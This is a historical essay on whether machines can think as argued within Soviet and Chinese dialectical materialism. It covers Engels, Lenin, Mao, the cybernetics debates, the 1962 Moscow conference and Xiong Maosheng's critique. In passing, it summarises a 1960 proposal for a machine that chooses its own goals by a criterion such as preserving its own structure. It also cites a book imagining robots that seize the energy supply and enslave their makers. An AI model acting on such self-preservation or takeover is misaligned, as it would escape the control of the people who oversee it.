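# Can machines think? The debate in Chinese dialectical materialism from the 1950s to today

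## What dialectical materialism says about mind and matter

Since the 1950s, philosophers and scientists in the People's Republic of China have argued over whether a machine could think. Most were Marxists, and most of the Marxists answered no. They reasoned from dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the ruling Communist Party. It holds that matter comes first and mind derives from it, and that matter develops through sudden leaps and through inner conflicts, which Marxists call contradictions. A companion doctrine, historical materialism, explains ideas and institutions by how people produce what they need to live.

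Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels developed both doctrines in the nineteenth century, Vladimir Lenin defended them in Russia, and Mao Zedong adapted them in China. None of them had thinking machines in mind. Chinese writers later had to derive an answer about computers from texts on the soul, the ape's hand and the boiling of water, so it is not surprising that they could reach more than one.

Engels wrote most of the relevant theory. Holubnychy points out in *Mao Tse-tung's Materialistic Dialectics* (1964) that Marx died before he could read either of Engels's two main works on the subject.

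### Matter first, then mind

In his short 1886 book *Ludwig Feuerbach and the End of Classical German Philosophy*, Engels divides philosophers by whether they consider spirit or nature primary. He calls those who put spirit first idealists and those who put nature first materialists. He thinks the idealists all end up believing that the world was created in some way.

He also has a theory of how people came to believe in a soul. Early people knew nothing of how their bodies worked, and they saw human figures in dreams. They concluded that thinking and sensing were done by a separate thing that lives in the body and leaves it at death. They had no reason to suppose that this soul later died a death of its own, so they came to believe it was immortal.

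Engels attributes thought to the brain rather than the soul. He credits the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach with concluding that consciousness and thinking, however far from the senses they may seem, are products of a bodily organ, and that mind is "merely the highest product of matter". Engels objects only that Feuerbach went no further.

Lenin took over the formula in 1908 in *Materialism and Empirio-criticism*, a polemic against Russian admirers of the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, who held that bodies are complexes of sensations. Lenin replies from ordinary physics that light waves of a certain length exist outside us, and that we see a colour when they strike the retina. He concludes that sensation depends on the retina, nerves and brain, and that thought and consciousness are the supreme product of "matter organised in a particular way". He also argues from geology that the earth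 existed before any creature could sense it, so it cannot consist of sensations.

Lenin's examples are all biological, and elsewhere in the book he ties sensation, in its well-defined form, to organic matter. But his phrase concerns how matter is organised and leaves open what it is made of. His definition of matter is just as broad. Yakhot quotes it in *What is Dialectical Materialism?*, a Soviet primer of 1965. Matter is a philosophical category for objective reality, which is whatever exists independently of us and can act on our senses, so the definition covers silicon as well as nerve tissue.

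The slogan that students of Marxism remember best, also from *Materialism and Empirio-Criticism*, is just as loose: mind is "a function of the brain, a reflection of the external world". A function can be something a particular organ does, as the stomach digests, or a job that something else might also do. Philosophers now call the second idea functionalism, the view that what makes a state mental is what it does, so that different materials could have it. Lenin had no need to choose between the two, because his opponent in that chapter, the philosopher Richard Avenarius, denied that the brain is the organ of thought at all. Lenin was ruling out thought without a brain, and nobody had asked him whether something else might do the brain's work.

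### Reflection

A materialist still has to explain how sensation arises, since the atoms in a brain are the same sort as those in a stone, and the stone feels nothing. Lenin conceded that science had not solved this problem, but he offered a conjecture while quoting Karl Pearson, an English follower of Mach. Pearson had written that it is illogical to call all matter conscious. Lenin added in brackets that it is logical, however, to say that all matter has a property akin to sensation, "the property of reflection".

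Jakušovaitė (1980) separates the two claims in that parenthesis: that matter has a quality comparable with sensation, and that this quality is the capacity for reflection. Later Marxists developed the idea into a scale. Mud keeps a footprint, a plant turns towards the light, an animal sees, and a human being forms a concept. Each registers what acts on it, and consciousness is the highest level. Although this is a lot to rest on one parenthesis, it means that mind no longer appears from nowhere. But a computer is also matter, so it must have a place on the scale too, and the argument then has to be about which level it occupies.

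Reflection also has a meaning in these texts that concerns truth. Engels asks whether our ideas can correctly reflect reality, and answers that people settle this through practice, meaning experiment and industry. They show that they understand a natural process when they can bring it about themselves and make it serve their purposes. So reflection in the Marxist sense, unlike reflection in a mirror, requires people to act on the world to find out whether their ideas are correct.

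### The hand, the voice and other people

The doctrine described so far could apply to a brain without a body. Engels's other main work, *Dialectics of Nature*, adds a history of how humans developed. Its 1876 essay on the transition from ape to man begins with apes that used their hands and feet differently when climbing trees. On level ground they began to walk upright, which freed their hands. In Engels's account, the free hand grew more skilful over thousands of generations as offspring inherited each gain. He therefore calls the hand a product of labour as well as its organ.

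Engels argues that labour also brought these creatures together. They helped one another more often, saw the use of it, and eventually "had something to say to one another". This need to speak slowly changed the larynx until it could form articulate sounds. Labour, later joined by speech, turned the ape's brain into the human one, and the better brain in turn improved both labour and speech. He thinks diet helped too, because meat fed the growing brain. Labour in the strict sense begins, for Engels, with making tools. Apes pick up clubs, he says, but no ape has ever made even the crudest stone knife.

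Biologists have dropped the essay's idea that offspring inherit skill acquired through use, though natural selection could explain much of the same development. Chinese philosophers took from the essay its order of events, in which the hand and society came first and thinking followed. They would use this order to argue that a machine lacks the conditions for thought because it neither labours nor lives among others.

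Engels was less strict about who can think than many who quoted him. He thought mammals could act consciously and with a plan, citing the English fox, which uses its knowledge of the country to shake off the hunt. He even allowed the parrot some understanding, which he judged informally by its performance. He said that a parrot taught to swear in a way that gives it an idea of what the words mean will, when teased, use them as correctly as a Berlin street trader. But he denied that animals master nature, because they use it as they find it, while people change it to serve ends fixed in advance.

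*The German Ideology*, an earlier manuscript that Marx wrote with Engels in 1845–46, gives society a larger role. It describes language as "practical consciousness" that exists for each person only because it also exists for other people. Marx and Engels argue that language, like consciousness, arises from the need to deal with others. Consciousness is therefore "from the very beginning a social product", and remains one for as long as human beings exist.

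The addition matters because if thought remains social throughout, a thinker has to belong to a society now, and a perfect copy of a brain might still lack something that thought requires. If society had only given thought its start, it would just be part of thought's history, like the trees our ape ancestors lived in. Marx was attacking German philosophers who treated consciousness as pure and self-sufficient, and he did not develop the point further.

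Mao returned to these themes in two talks in August 1964, which survive in a collection of his unpublished speeches. Chinese tradition honours human beings as the thinking creature and the spirit of all things. In *关于哲学问题的讲话* ("Talk on Questions of Philosophy"), Mao (1964) asks who elected them and answers that they appointed themselves. He prefers to call them social animals that make tools, and estimates that their brains and hands took at least a million years to develop. He also rejects the idea that only humans could ever have two hands, since horses, cattle and sheep are still evolving.

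Six days later Mao (1964), in *关于阪田文章的谈话* ("Talk on Sakata's Article"; Sakata was a Japanese physicist), described tools as extensions of human organs: the hoe extends the arm and the telescope extends the eye. He said animals' heads contain no concepts, a harsher view than Engels took of the parrot. He also predicted that humanity would die out and that something more advanced would replace it. He did not say whether this could be a machine, and nothing in the talk rules out thinking machines.

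### Forms of motion

Some eighteenth-century materialists declared that man is a machine. Marxists call this view mechanical materialism and reject it. Engels excuses it as a product of its time, when mechanics was the only natural science anywhere near complete. He says the laws of mechanics still hold in chemical reactions and living bodies, but "other, higher laws" push them into the background there.

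*Dialectics of Nature* turns this into a system. Engels uses "motion" for every kind of change, from a change of place to thinking, and ranks the kinds. The textbook version orders them from lowest to highest as mechanical, physical, chemical, biological and social. Each form grows out of the ones below it and depends on them, but has its own laws. In a note applying this to the mind, Engels writes that experimenters will certainly one day trace thought to molecular and chemical motions in the brain. He then asks whether that would be all there is to thought, and plainly expects the answer to be no.

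One form changes into the next by a law that Engels took from the philosopher Hegel, the change of quantity into quality. Water that is gradually heated only gets hotter until it reaches the boiling point, where it becomes steam. A molecule with three oxygen atoms instead of two is ozone, a gas with different properties. Marxists call this a qualitative difference, meaning a difference in kind that more of the same does not remove by itself.

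This law supports both sides of the debate about machines. Steam differs in kind from water, so a brain may differ in kind from a calculating machine. But water turns into steam just by being heated, so perhaps a machine would begin to think if enough switches were added.

Mao's essay "On Contradiction" (1937) contains a reply, though he wrote it with politics in mind. He argues that change comes mainly from the contradictions inside a thing, and that outside causes work only through them. Warmth can turn an egg into a chicken, but not a stone. He also argues that each form of motion is defined by its own particular contradiction, and that each science studies one such contradiction. A summary by The Communists, a British party, gives the examples of action and reaction in mechanics and positive and negative in physics. It also uses the example of a thunderstorm, in which light, sound and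 electricity occur together but remain separate forms.

On this view, the fact that brains and computers both run on electrical signals is only weak evidence that computers can think. Deciding the question requires identifying the contradiction particular to thinking and determining whether the machine has it. Chinese philosophers later argued on these grounds that brain and computer belong to different forms of motion. The example of the egg and the stone shows that the starting material matters, but not whether a computer is made of the right material for thinking.

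Mao also thought that one form of motion could turn into another. In the talk of 24 August 1964, he gave the example of a power station, where four different forms of motion follow one another. He asked what form of motion burning coal is, and Yu Guangyuan, a philosopher and science official, answered that it is energy released when the outer electrons of atoms change their orbits. Mao added that this motion makes steam expand, the steam turns the rotor, and electricity comes out along the copper wire.

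Mao had also revised Engels's three laws of dialectics: the unity of opposites, the change of quantity into quality, and the negation of the negation, by which whatever overturns an earlier stage is itself overturned. He kept only the unity of opposites as basic, treated quantity and quality as one pair of opposites among others, and said that the negation of the negation does not exist. Shortly before these talks, Holubnychy wrote that Mao's dialectics was discernibly different from that of Marx, Engels and Lenin, and suspected that Mao had read fewer Marxist classics than Chinese ones.

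### Three Chinese words

English speakers slide between "thinking", "consciousness" and "intelligence". The Chinese debate depends on keeping them apart.

*Siwei*, thinking, is the activity of forming concepts, judging and inferring, and it is the word used in the Chinese question "can machines think?". In Mao's account of knowledge, it belongs to the rational stage. Perceptions accumulate until they bring about a leap from perceptual to rational knowledge, and a person has concepts only after that leap. *Yishi*, consciousness, is broader. In Chinese Marxist usage it covers all of human mental life as a reflection of the world, including feelings, purposes and beliefs about society. English-speaking philosophers often use "consciousness" to mean only subjective experience, such as how it feels to be in pain or to see red, so translations can mislead. *Zhineng*, intelligence, is the ability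 to solve problems. It is also the word used in *rengong zhineng*, the Chinese name for artificial intelligence, so a Marxist can use that name without conceding that machines can think.

A program that finds proofs of theorems has *zhineng*, because it solves problems. It has no *yishi*, because it has no needs, no dealings with other people, and no life in which its theorems could matter. Whether it has *siwei* is less clear. It infers, which is part of the definition, but the two sides went on to dispute questions such as whether it forms concepts or only handles concepts that mathematicians formed.

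### A doctrine that points both ways

Materialists deny that there is a soul. They hold that matter thinks when it is organised in the right way, and it would be strange if only one kind of matter could ever be organised that way. Someone who accepts that the brain is wholly material, but insists that no arrangement of other material could think, needs to explain what the brain has that other material must lack. Without an explanation, they seem to be assuming something like the soul that materialists deny.

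Engels supplies a model for optimists about machine thought. His favourite proof that people can know nature is the case of alizarin, a red dye that once came only from the root of the madder plant. When chemists learned to make it more cheaply from coal tar, it was no longer a mystery. Engels does not extend the example to the mind, but it is a short step to argue that making thought would be the best possible evidence that people understood it.

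The Marxist account of how thought arose, however, gives a reason to doubt that machines can think. On this account, thinking developed through evolution, then through manual labour, speech and life in society, and a machine assembled by an engineer has none of that history. An obvious objection is that a thing's origin does not determine what it is. Alizarin made from coal tar, for example, is the same dye as alizarin from the madder plant. But a forged banknote can be physically identical to a real one and still not be money, because being money depends on having a certain role in a society. If Marx meant it when he wrote that consciousness remains a social product, then thought is more like the banknote than the dye, and copying the brain's workings would not be enough to produce it. The classic texts contain support for both comparisons but no discussion of which is the better one.

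The pressure to decide came from outside Marxism. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics (in Chinese *kongzhilun*, "theory of control"), claiming that a single theory of messages and feedback covers control and communication in both animals and machines. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, and proposed replacing the question with a test of whether a computer, answering typed questions, could pass for a human.

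## The Soviet debate on cybernetics and its arrival in China

Wiener's idea of a single theory for animals and machines reached the Soviet Union in the last years of Stalin's rule, when the party was campaigning against American influence on scholarship. Writers in the main philosophy journals and the popular press attacked cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", as Kirtchik recounts in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023). The attack remembered longest was in the 1954 edition of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary*, which called cybernetics reactionary and an ideological weapon of imperialism. Besides these insults, the entry made one philosophical charge, that cyberneticists were mechanical materialists who missed the qualitative difference between objects of different kinds.

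Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* ("Towards the History of Cybernetics in the USSR"), doubts that philosophers ever organised a persecution. Stalin died in 1953, and his heirs were too preoccupied with the struggle for power to order a campaign against cybernetics. Krushanov also repeats a story that the dictionary entry came from a deputy to Sergei Lebedev, who designed the first Soviet computer, but the story goes back to an anonymous source in someone else's book, so it is weak evidence. The attacks did not stop anyone from building computers, which the army wanted. Officers could also read Wiener's book in the closed sections of libraries, and it was relevant to them because Wiener had developed his ideas while trying to improve anti-aircraft fire. Several of the first Soviet advocates of cybernetics were military men, including Aksel Berg, an admiral and engineer.

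The official attitude changed within a few years. In 1955 the journal *Problems of Philosophy*, which had printed an attack on cybernetics two years earlier, published a favourable article by the Marxist philosopher Ernest Kol'man. The party congress of 1956 relaxed intellectual life further. By 1959 Shreyder, in the encyclopedia article *Cybernetics*, could openly describe the field to Soviet doctors as the science of the general laws of control. In the same year the Academy of Sciences put Berg in charge of a council on cybernetics, which soon began publishing a series called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. The Soviet economy had become very hard to run from the centre, and people hoped that a science of control would help.

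None of this settled whether machines could think. Kirtchik finds that many enthusiasts for cybernetics thought they could not, as did its orthodox critics. Others avoided the question. Kitov (1962), in the encyclopedia entry *Cybernetics*, looked forward to an "informational symbiosis" of people and machines, in which people pose problems and form hypotheses while machines gather material and calculate.

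### Marxists on both sides

In 1960 a Soviet philosophy journal printed an exchange in which both sides argued as dialectical materialists. M. N. Andryushchenko had written that a machine cannot think, since it has no aims, needs or criteria of its own. In *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1960) replied that Marxism does not require this conclusion.

They first reject the charge that belief in thinking machines is idealist. A machine is a material object, so a thinking machine would be one more case of matter that thinks. They also deny that the belief is mechanistic. Life came from lifeless matter as its organisation grew more complex, and a scientist who made a living thing artificially would not have reduced life to chemistry. In the same way, a sufficiently complex machine might acquire a new quality akin to thinking. They say that insisting thought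 can arise only from life is the sort of Earth-centred prejudice that Engels ridiculed.

They also describe how a machine might come to have a goal. Its designers give it a general algorithm, artificial senses and a store of human knowledge. The machine uses these to construct several possible programs for its own behaviour, then picks the best by some criterion, such as preserving its own structure. It sets a goal by choosing a program and pursues that goal by running it.

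Andryushchenko answered them in the same issue. She argued that not every increase in quantity brings a new quality, and that a machine with more electronic tubes is just a more complicated physical system. It lacks metabolism. An organism has to exchange substances with its surroundings or it falls apart, whereas a computer lasts best when left untouched. An organism's needs come from this exchange, sensation develops to serve those needs, and in human society theoretical thought eventually develops too.

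Her most telling example is a cybernetic toy that "learns" to steer round an obstacle. It seems to have acquired a conditioned reflex, but the collision never hurt it, and its designer could just as well have made it keep hitting the obstacle. She also uses Marx's comparison of the architect and the bee to argue that two different processes can produce the same result. Bees build cells that use the least wax for the space, a problem that mathematicians solved only in the nineteenth century, yet nobody concludes that bees are cleverer than mathematicians. Marx said that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he first builds the structure in his head.

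The example of the bee shows that good results are not enough. The argument from metabolism is weaker, because it explains how organisms came to have needs but not why nothing else could have them. A machine that worked to preserve itself would seem to have at least one need. Andryushchenko would say that this need belongs to the engineer. Evolution gave us our needs too, but she notes that for Marxists nature as a whole has no goals, so our needs can belong only to us.

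The two sides were closer than they sound. Andryushchenko accepts that people might build a machine with a quality analogous to consciousness, and objects only to calling it thought. She also expects "great victories" from attempts to produce mental phenomena by organic synthesis, so she does not object in principle to making a mind, provided it is made from organic material.

### Moscow, June 1962

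On 1 and 2 June 1962, more than a thousand people attended a conference in Moscow on the philosophical problems of cybernetics. Semkov's *The Philosophical Questions of Cybernetics* (1962) reported on it for the journal of the Academy of Sciences. Berg opened by reminding the audience how much the party programme expected of the new science, but they were more interested in living things and the mind than in engineering.

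The boldest speakers were mathematicians. Viktor Glushkov, a leading computer scientist from Kyiv, argued that an artificial system could model any form of human thought as the transformation of information, even with only the programming principles already known. He also argued that a machine could be cleverer than its maker, since teachers cannot necessarily do everything their pupils later do, and even simple programs could already establish facts that their programmers had not known. He suggested that a machine supplied with the laws of heredity, mutation and natural selection could in theory model the whole of evolution as information, up to any level of consciousness. His colleagues had tried this on a small scale.

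Andrei Kolmogorov, the founder of modern probability theory, wanted to define life and thought without arbitrary assumptions about the underlying physical processes. He defined simulating a system as using other materials to build a new system with the same organisation in all essentials. On this definition, a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being is itself a thinking being. This functionalist view rules out the usual reply that simulating something is not the same as having it. But it leaves open which features are essential, and a Marxist could still say that belonging to a society is one of them.

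Another speaker, I. B. Novik, connected the subject with Lenin. Novik argued that if information is a kind of ordered reflection, then brains and machines can be compared by an objective standard, since both reflect. Semkov quoted Lenin's remark that the unity of nature shows in how the same differential equations appear in different fields. Lenin was thinking of liquids and electricity, but Semkov thought the similarities between people and machines should be explained in the same way.

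*Integrating Humans with Machines*, Zhang's study of cybernetics and Chinese science fiction, summarises a review of the conference from a Soviet psychology journal. Mathematicians and engineers tended to say that machines could think, while people from the humanities and natural sciences had more reservations. Supporters argued that anyone who accepts the analogy between human and machine behaviour could consider machines conscious. Opponents replied that consciousness is a product of the social relations of labour. These arguments address different questions, since one concerns what a thing does and the other where consciousness comes from. Semkov reported that the discussion had not yet produced enough basis for a clear solution.

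In the following years Soviet opinion settled on the view that computers are tools to think with. Kirtchik identifies two arguments that writers constantly repeated for this view. One was that machines calculate but cannot create anything new. This argument depended on what machines could do at the time, and it soon became outdated. In *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis (1968) recall a French physiologist who said in 1955 that machines could not learn or pass from the concrete to the abstract, and they remark that most such claims were already groundless.

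The second argument, that human thought is social, does not depend on the state of technology. In their foreword, Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis use it to argue that intelligence is a relative concept that applies only to social objects and is meaningless outside society. They add that if science ever grew artificial organisms with mental life, there would hardly be a reason to call them machines. In the same volume, Kolmogorov complains about people who escape hard questions by restricting their definitions. The complaint seems fair, since on the editors' terms no discovery could ever count as a thinking machine.

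Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer who wrote science fiction, argued that machines do not think in his 1961 story "The Game". The organiser of a congress of young mathematicians arranges 1,400 of them in a stadium and has them pass ones and zeros to one another according to fixed rules. After some hours they learn that together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. None of them knew they were translating, and the organiser concludes that machines do not think either. The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, the "Chinese room", in 1980. Both arguments face the objection that a whole can understand something its parts do not, as a translator understands Portuguese although no single nerve cell in the translator's brain does.

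### Gáspár's aeroplanes

The most thorough Marxist reply to these arguments came from Hungary. András Gáspár's 1976 paper *A gépi gondolkodás lehetőségének tagadásával kapcsolatos szemléleti korlátokról* ("On the Limits of Outlook Connected with Denying the Possibility of Machine Thought") examines the case against machine thought as Hungarian readers knew it, largely from Soviet essays of 1961. Gáspár admits that, influenced by the books he had read, he first tried to prove that machines could not think, but found that he could not defend any of the arguments.

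Gáspár's favourite method is to take a statement about thinking and rewrite it about flying. The Soviet philosopher S. M. Shalyutin had said that it makes no sense to ask whether a microscope sees better than a person, because it is the person who sees better with the microscope. In Gáspár's version, an aeroplane does not fly, and people merely fly better with one. He thinks the mistake is to look only at a machine's relation to its owner. A machine also has a relation to its surroundings, so an aeroplane can itself fly even though it is somebody's tool.

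He treats the argument from labour in the same way. Thought first arose through labour, just as flight first arose through biology, yet engineers did not have to repeat the evolution of birds. Whether people can understand and reproduce something is a separate question from how it first arose. He answers the objection that thinking machines would reduce a higher form of motion to a lower one by asking whether the aeroplane reduced birds to a lower form of motion.

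Other critics argued from the fact that a machine follows a program. Gáspár accepts that a program must exist before it runs, but says a person need not write it, because other programs could produce it inside the machine. One Soviet author had claimed that a machine's first program already contains, as abstract possibilities, every program the machine will later work out. Gáspár replies that, by this reasoning, a newborn already knows everything it will ever learn.

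Opponents also liked to quote Lenin as saying that where there is no brain, there is no thought. Gáspár answers that Lenin was not considering robots. He also appeals to his opponents' own Marxist principle that the world is knowable. In his view, anyone who says that science can never model the functions of the brain is saying that it can never know them, and is making thought into a mystery again. This is close to Engels's argument about the red dye.

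Gáspár rejected Turing's imitation test because, however many good answers a machine gives, we have no guarantee that the next will be good unless we know what inside the machine produces them. He proposed that researchers first explain the structure and working of the human brain, then build computer modules organised in the same way, and finally educate the robot. He did not expect truly thinking robots in the near future, although he believed researchers would explain the psychological side of human consciousness within a few years. He thought the robot would think, but in a way so different from human consciousness that nobody would be entitled to call it consciousness.

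The comparison with flight is a good reply to the claim that only living tissue can think. It is a weaker reply to the argument that thinking requires society. Anything that stays up and moves through the air is flying, but thinking may depend on society, just as a banknote is money only within one. Gáspár himself grants that no thinking exists without society, and describes the "software" of the human mind as mostly social in origin, which is why he gives his robot a schooling. But he mostly just lists the objections about interests, ideology and living among other people, and says how one might answer them.

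### "Brain mechanism" becomes "theory of control"

Before cybernetics existed, Wiener spent the academic year 1935–36 teaching at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he and the engineer Lee Yuk-wing tried to build an analogue computer, as Wang recounts in *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*. In the 1950s, however, Chinese readers learned about cybernetics largely from Russian-language sources.

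Russian authors could write "cybernetics" in their own alphabet, as *kibernetika*, but Chinese translators had to choose characters for it, whose meanings would tell readers what kind of subject it was. According to Peng Yongdong's 2004 history of cybernetics in China from 1929 to 1966, on which Zhang draws, a 1953 Chinese list of Soviet journal articles gave the word as *jixie lun*, "mechanism". When the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* came out in Chinese two years later, with its hostile entry on cybernetics, the translators called the subject *danao jixie lun*, "brain mechanism theory". Zhang suggests that the name soon fell out of favour because it sounded like mechanical materialism, which Marxists rejected.

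The Chinese name for cybernetics became a problem when Jing Song and Hu Ping, editors of a journal of translations, wanted to publish Kol'man's favourable article. They consulted Gong Yuzhi, a young theorist in the science division of the party's Propaganda Department, and decided on *kongzhilun*, "theory of control". Peng heard this story from Gong in an interview, so it depends on one participant's memory of events several decades earlier.

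*Kongzhilun* is a reasonable translation, since the Greek word behind "cybernetics" means the art of control, as Shreyder had told his medical readers. But Wiener's subtitle was *Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, and the Chinese name kept only "control". In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow had argued that animals and some machines reach their goals in the same way, by measuring how far they are from the goal and correcting their course (negative feedback), and that scientists could therefore study both with the same methods. Zhang argues that the name "brain mechanism theory" made people ask whether the brain works like a machine and whether a machine might think, while "theory of control" made them think of automatic factories. The new name also differs by only one character from *kongzhi lilun*, the ordinary term for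 the mathematical control theory that engineers use.

When the editors removed an insult, they also removed a philosophical question. This probably helped the science, which could now develop in China without anyone having to defend a theory of the mind.

The best-known Chinese work in the field, Qian Xuesen's *Engineering Cybernetics*, took a similar approach. Zheng (2001), in *钱学森与控制论* ("Qian Xuesen and Engineering Cybernetics"), describes Qian's approach as turning principles that work in engineering practice into theory, then using the theory to solve further engineering problems. Qian, a rocket scientist who had advised the US Air Force, wrote the book under partial house arrest in the United States, where the authorities suspected him of communist sympathies. He published it in English in 1954 and sailed for China the next year, after the United States agreed to exchange him for eleven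 captured pilots. A Chinese edition followed in 1958.

Qian's ambitions extended beyond machinery. According to Wang, he discussed on the ship home how mathematical planning methods might serve a socialist economy. The cybernetics laboratory he helped set up in 1962 drew a third of its staff from the social sciences. But he was then interested in controlling missiles and organising production, and proposed a science of thinking only much later.

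Some Chinese discussion of the brain continued. On 20 July 1959 the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, published "Cybernetics and the Brain" by Liu Shiyi, a psychologist with a Soviet doctorate. China had only just begun to build computers. CUHK Library's history of the period dates the first, the 103, to 1958, and its successor, which could perform 10,000 operations a second, to 1959. Liu described an artificial hand that visitors to the Soviet pavilion at the 1958 Brussels World's Fair had seen working under "mind control". He argued that research on memory and thought would help people to design programs for automated production. Liu was therefore willing to compare brains with machines, but he studied the brain for what it could teach engineers. Zhang finds the same priorities in Chinese science fiction of the early 1960s. In one children's story, a man thinks that bioelectric control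 is a good method of automation, and a metal hand in another room writes the thought down.

In 1963 the psychologist Xu Shijing published a shortened translation of the Soviet review of the Moscow conference, which let Chinese readers follow the argument about machine thought itself. It appeared in the Chinese journal for the dialectics of nature, the academic field that covers the philosophy of science and technology. The review fills only three pages, but it included both the case for conscious machines and the reply based on labour, and it showed that Soviet scholars disagreed. In December of that year Mao read another report on the Soviet debate and wrote notes on it.

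## How the answer "no" became official in China, 1963 to 1976

Mao read about the Soviet debate in *Internal Reference*, a bulletin that the state news agency, Xinhua, produced for officials. On 11 December 1963 it carried an article reporting that discussion of cybernetics among Soviet scholars had become lively since the Soviet party congress of October 1961. Mao's comments on the article take up at most two pages in the tenth volume of his manuscripts, which a party press published in 1996.

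Zhang describes three of Mao's comments. Some Soviet scholars were unconvinced that machines can think, but wanted more research on the symbiosis of people and machines. Mao labelled them "reconciliationists" (*tiaohe pai*). Others held that machines differ from people because people can create, and he labelled them the "prudent ones" (*shenzhong pai*). He was harshest about the idea of using cybernetics to solve problems in human society, which he called "a metaphysical theory of subjective idealism".

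Zhang concludes that Mao denounced the possibility that machines could think, but the labels Mao used do not establish this. The scholars he called "prudent" were doubters, and the word sounds like approval, so he probably leaned towards no. "Reconciliationist" is a party insult for someone who smooths over a conflict that ought to be fought out, but the scholars he gave that label were not convinced that machines think either. Zhang reports no comment from Mao on the scholars who said outright that machines can think, which would be the most useful evidence. Mao may have thought a thinking machine impossible, or only that nobody had made a good case for one.

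Mao did expressly reject social cybernetics. A web essay, *History of AI Development in China and its Entrepreneurial and Innovative Capabilities*, calls it the only view he rejected in this way, and the comments that Zhang quotes support this. Zhang suggests a philosophical reason. Mao believed that societies change through their own contradictions, and he called a theory metaphysical when it explained social change by outside causes. Politics may have mattered as much. Soviet enthusiasts hoped that cybernetics would help Moscow run the economy, and in a 1956 speech that Wang quotes, Mao had warned against copying the Soviet habit of concentrating everything in the central authorities. Neither objection has much to do with whether a machine could have a mind.

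He does not seem to have spent long on the question. In his talks of August 1964 he discussed tools as extensions of human organs and whatever would one day replace humanity, but did not mention thinking machines.

### The answer before Mao's notes

Chinese writers had taken a position before Mao did. Near the front of its first issue for 1963, the dialectics-of-nature journal printed an outline by Lu San on the "ideological struggle" over the achievements of cybernetics. Xu Shijing's translation of the Soviet conference review appeared some forty pages later, near the back, so the verdict came before the debate. "Lu San" is probably a pseudonym, since the two characters are also the formal numerals for six and three, matching the year 1963.

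Lu San defined cybernetics as "the theoretical summary of automatic control technology", leaving out animals, which Wiener had included. Under this definition, anyone who uses cybernetics to draw conclusions about the mind has moved from science into ideology. Lu San then blamed the belief in thinking machines on capitalist production. According to Zhang's summary of the outline, capitalists in this system belittle what is unique about people by equating them with machines.

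Xiong Maosheng, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, finished a longer treatment of the question on 16 November 1963. The university's journal published it in 1975, after Xiong's death, as *围绕“机器能否思维”的思想斗争* ("The Ideological Struggle over Whether Machines Can Think") (Xiong 1975). The editors introduced it as reference material that Xiong had been in charge of compiling, so colleagues or students may have written parts of it.

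Xiong's essay opens with a list of jobs for which automatic machines already existed in at least a basic form, including driving trains, translating, running libraries and diagnosing illness. Researchers were also working on programs that would write other programs, and on mechanisms that imitate the way animals learn. Xiong accepts all of this and objects only to the philosophical conclusions that people drew from it. In two of the essay's four parts, Xiong argues that these conclusions are false because a computer is a tool like a telescope and because machines and brains belong to different forms of motion. The other two parts are about the politics of the people who draw these conclusions.

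Xiong's essay is dated twenty-five days before the Xinhua article. The editors of 1975 may have touched up his wording, but Lu San's outline had reached readers even before the date on Xiong's essay. So Chinese philosophers had put the negative answer in writing before Mao commented on the subject. Few of them can have seen his comments, which were written on an internal bulletin, and they hardly needed to, because they could put the answer together from Engels and from Mao's 1937 essay.

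They also had a motive to disagree with Moscow. Cao, Zhao and colleagues, in *AI in China*, date the decline in relations between China and the Soviet Union to 1958. In 1960 the Soviet Union recalled its experts, who took most of their documents and equipment with them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences then dropped 21 of 122 listed projects but kept all those on computing and semiconductors. The government needed computers, but it lost nothing by rejecting the idea that they might think.

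In Moscow, those who argued that machines could think had powerful supporters, including some of the Soviet Union's leading mathematicians. The 1962 conference treated cybernetics as the most important part of the scientific foundation of dialectical materialism. Zhang's survey of the Chinese press in these years includes no Chinese author who argued that machines could think. Soviet opinion also settled on the view that computers are tools, so by the end of the decade the usual answer was much the same in both countries. But Soviet journals had published both sides of the debate, while in China it became dangerous to have published the argument that machines could think.

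### The class argument

In August 1964 Mao told a group of philosophers that there can be philosophy only where there is class struggle, and that they should go down to the countryside to take part in it. Philosophers who worked on that principle had to say which class the belief in thinking machines served, rather than treat it as an ordinary mistake.

Xiong gives the fullest version of the argument. Under capitalism, workers do not own the machines they work with. To the owner, a machine and a hired worker are both means of making a profit, so either can replace the other and they compete for the same work. In Xiong's view, people who set humans against machines and ask which performs better are only repeating in theory what the owner does in practice. Xiong also traces the dream of replacing people altogether to owners' fear of strikes and revolutions, which an automatic machine will never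 start.

Xiong also attacks what the essay calls "electronic salvation". Some Western writers had promised that computers would manage society well enough to prevent strikes, end unemployment and cure inflation. For Xiong, such promises distract people from the struggle that would really change society. Mao condemned something similar a few weeks later.

Other Western writers were gloomy. Xiong cites *The Age of Robots*, which describes a future in which robots gather experience, become aware of their independence, seize the energy supply and enslave their former masters. Xiong attributes this to the despair of scientists who sense that capitalism is dying but mistake its end for the end of humanity. The main example is Wiener, who feared that governments would use automatic control in war and that it would put masses of people out of work. He wanted a society not based on buying and selling,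 but had very little hope that cybernetics would do more good than harm.

Xiong's own evidence weakens this explanation. The essay quotes a British mathematician, clearly Turing, who expected people to speak of thinking machines by the end of the century. It also quotes a British opponent in the words of John Lucas, an Oxford philosopher who argued in 1961 that a living mind can always outdo a fixed formal system. Turing and Lucas both lived in capitalist Britain but came to opposite conclusions. Soviet scholars had also disagreed with one another at the 1962 conference, decades after their country got rid of its capitalists.

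Chinese Marxists could reply that Soviet society was turning capitalist again, so its scientists might well pick up capitalist ideas. From the 1960s their party accused the Soviet leaders of revisionism, meaning that they had abandoned Marxism, and Xiong mentions "modern revisionists" beside the bourgeois thinkers. This reply does not explain why so many other Soviet scientists rejected the same ideas. It also rules out any counterexample to the theory, because anyone who says machines can think then counts as bourgeois, wherever they live.

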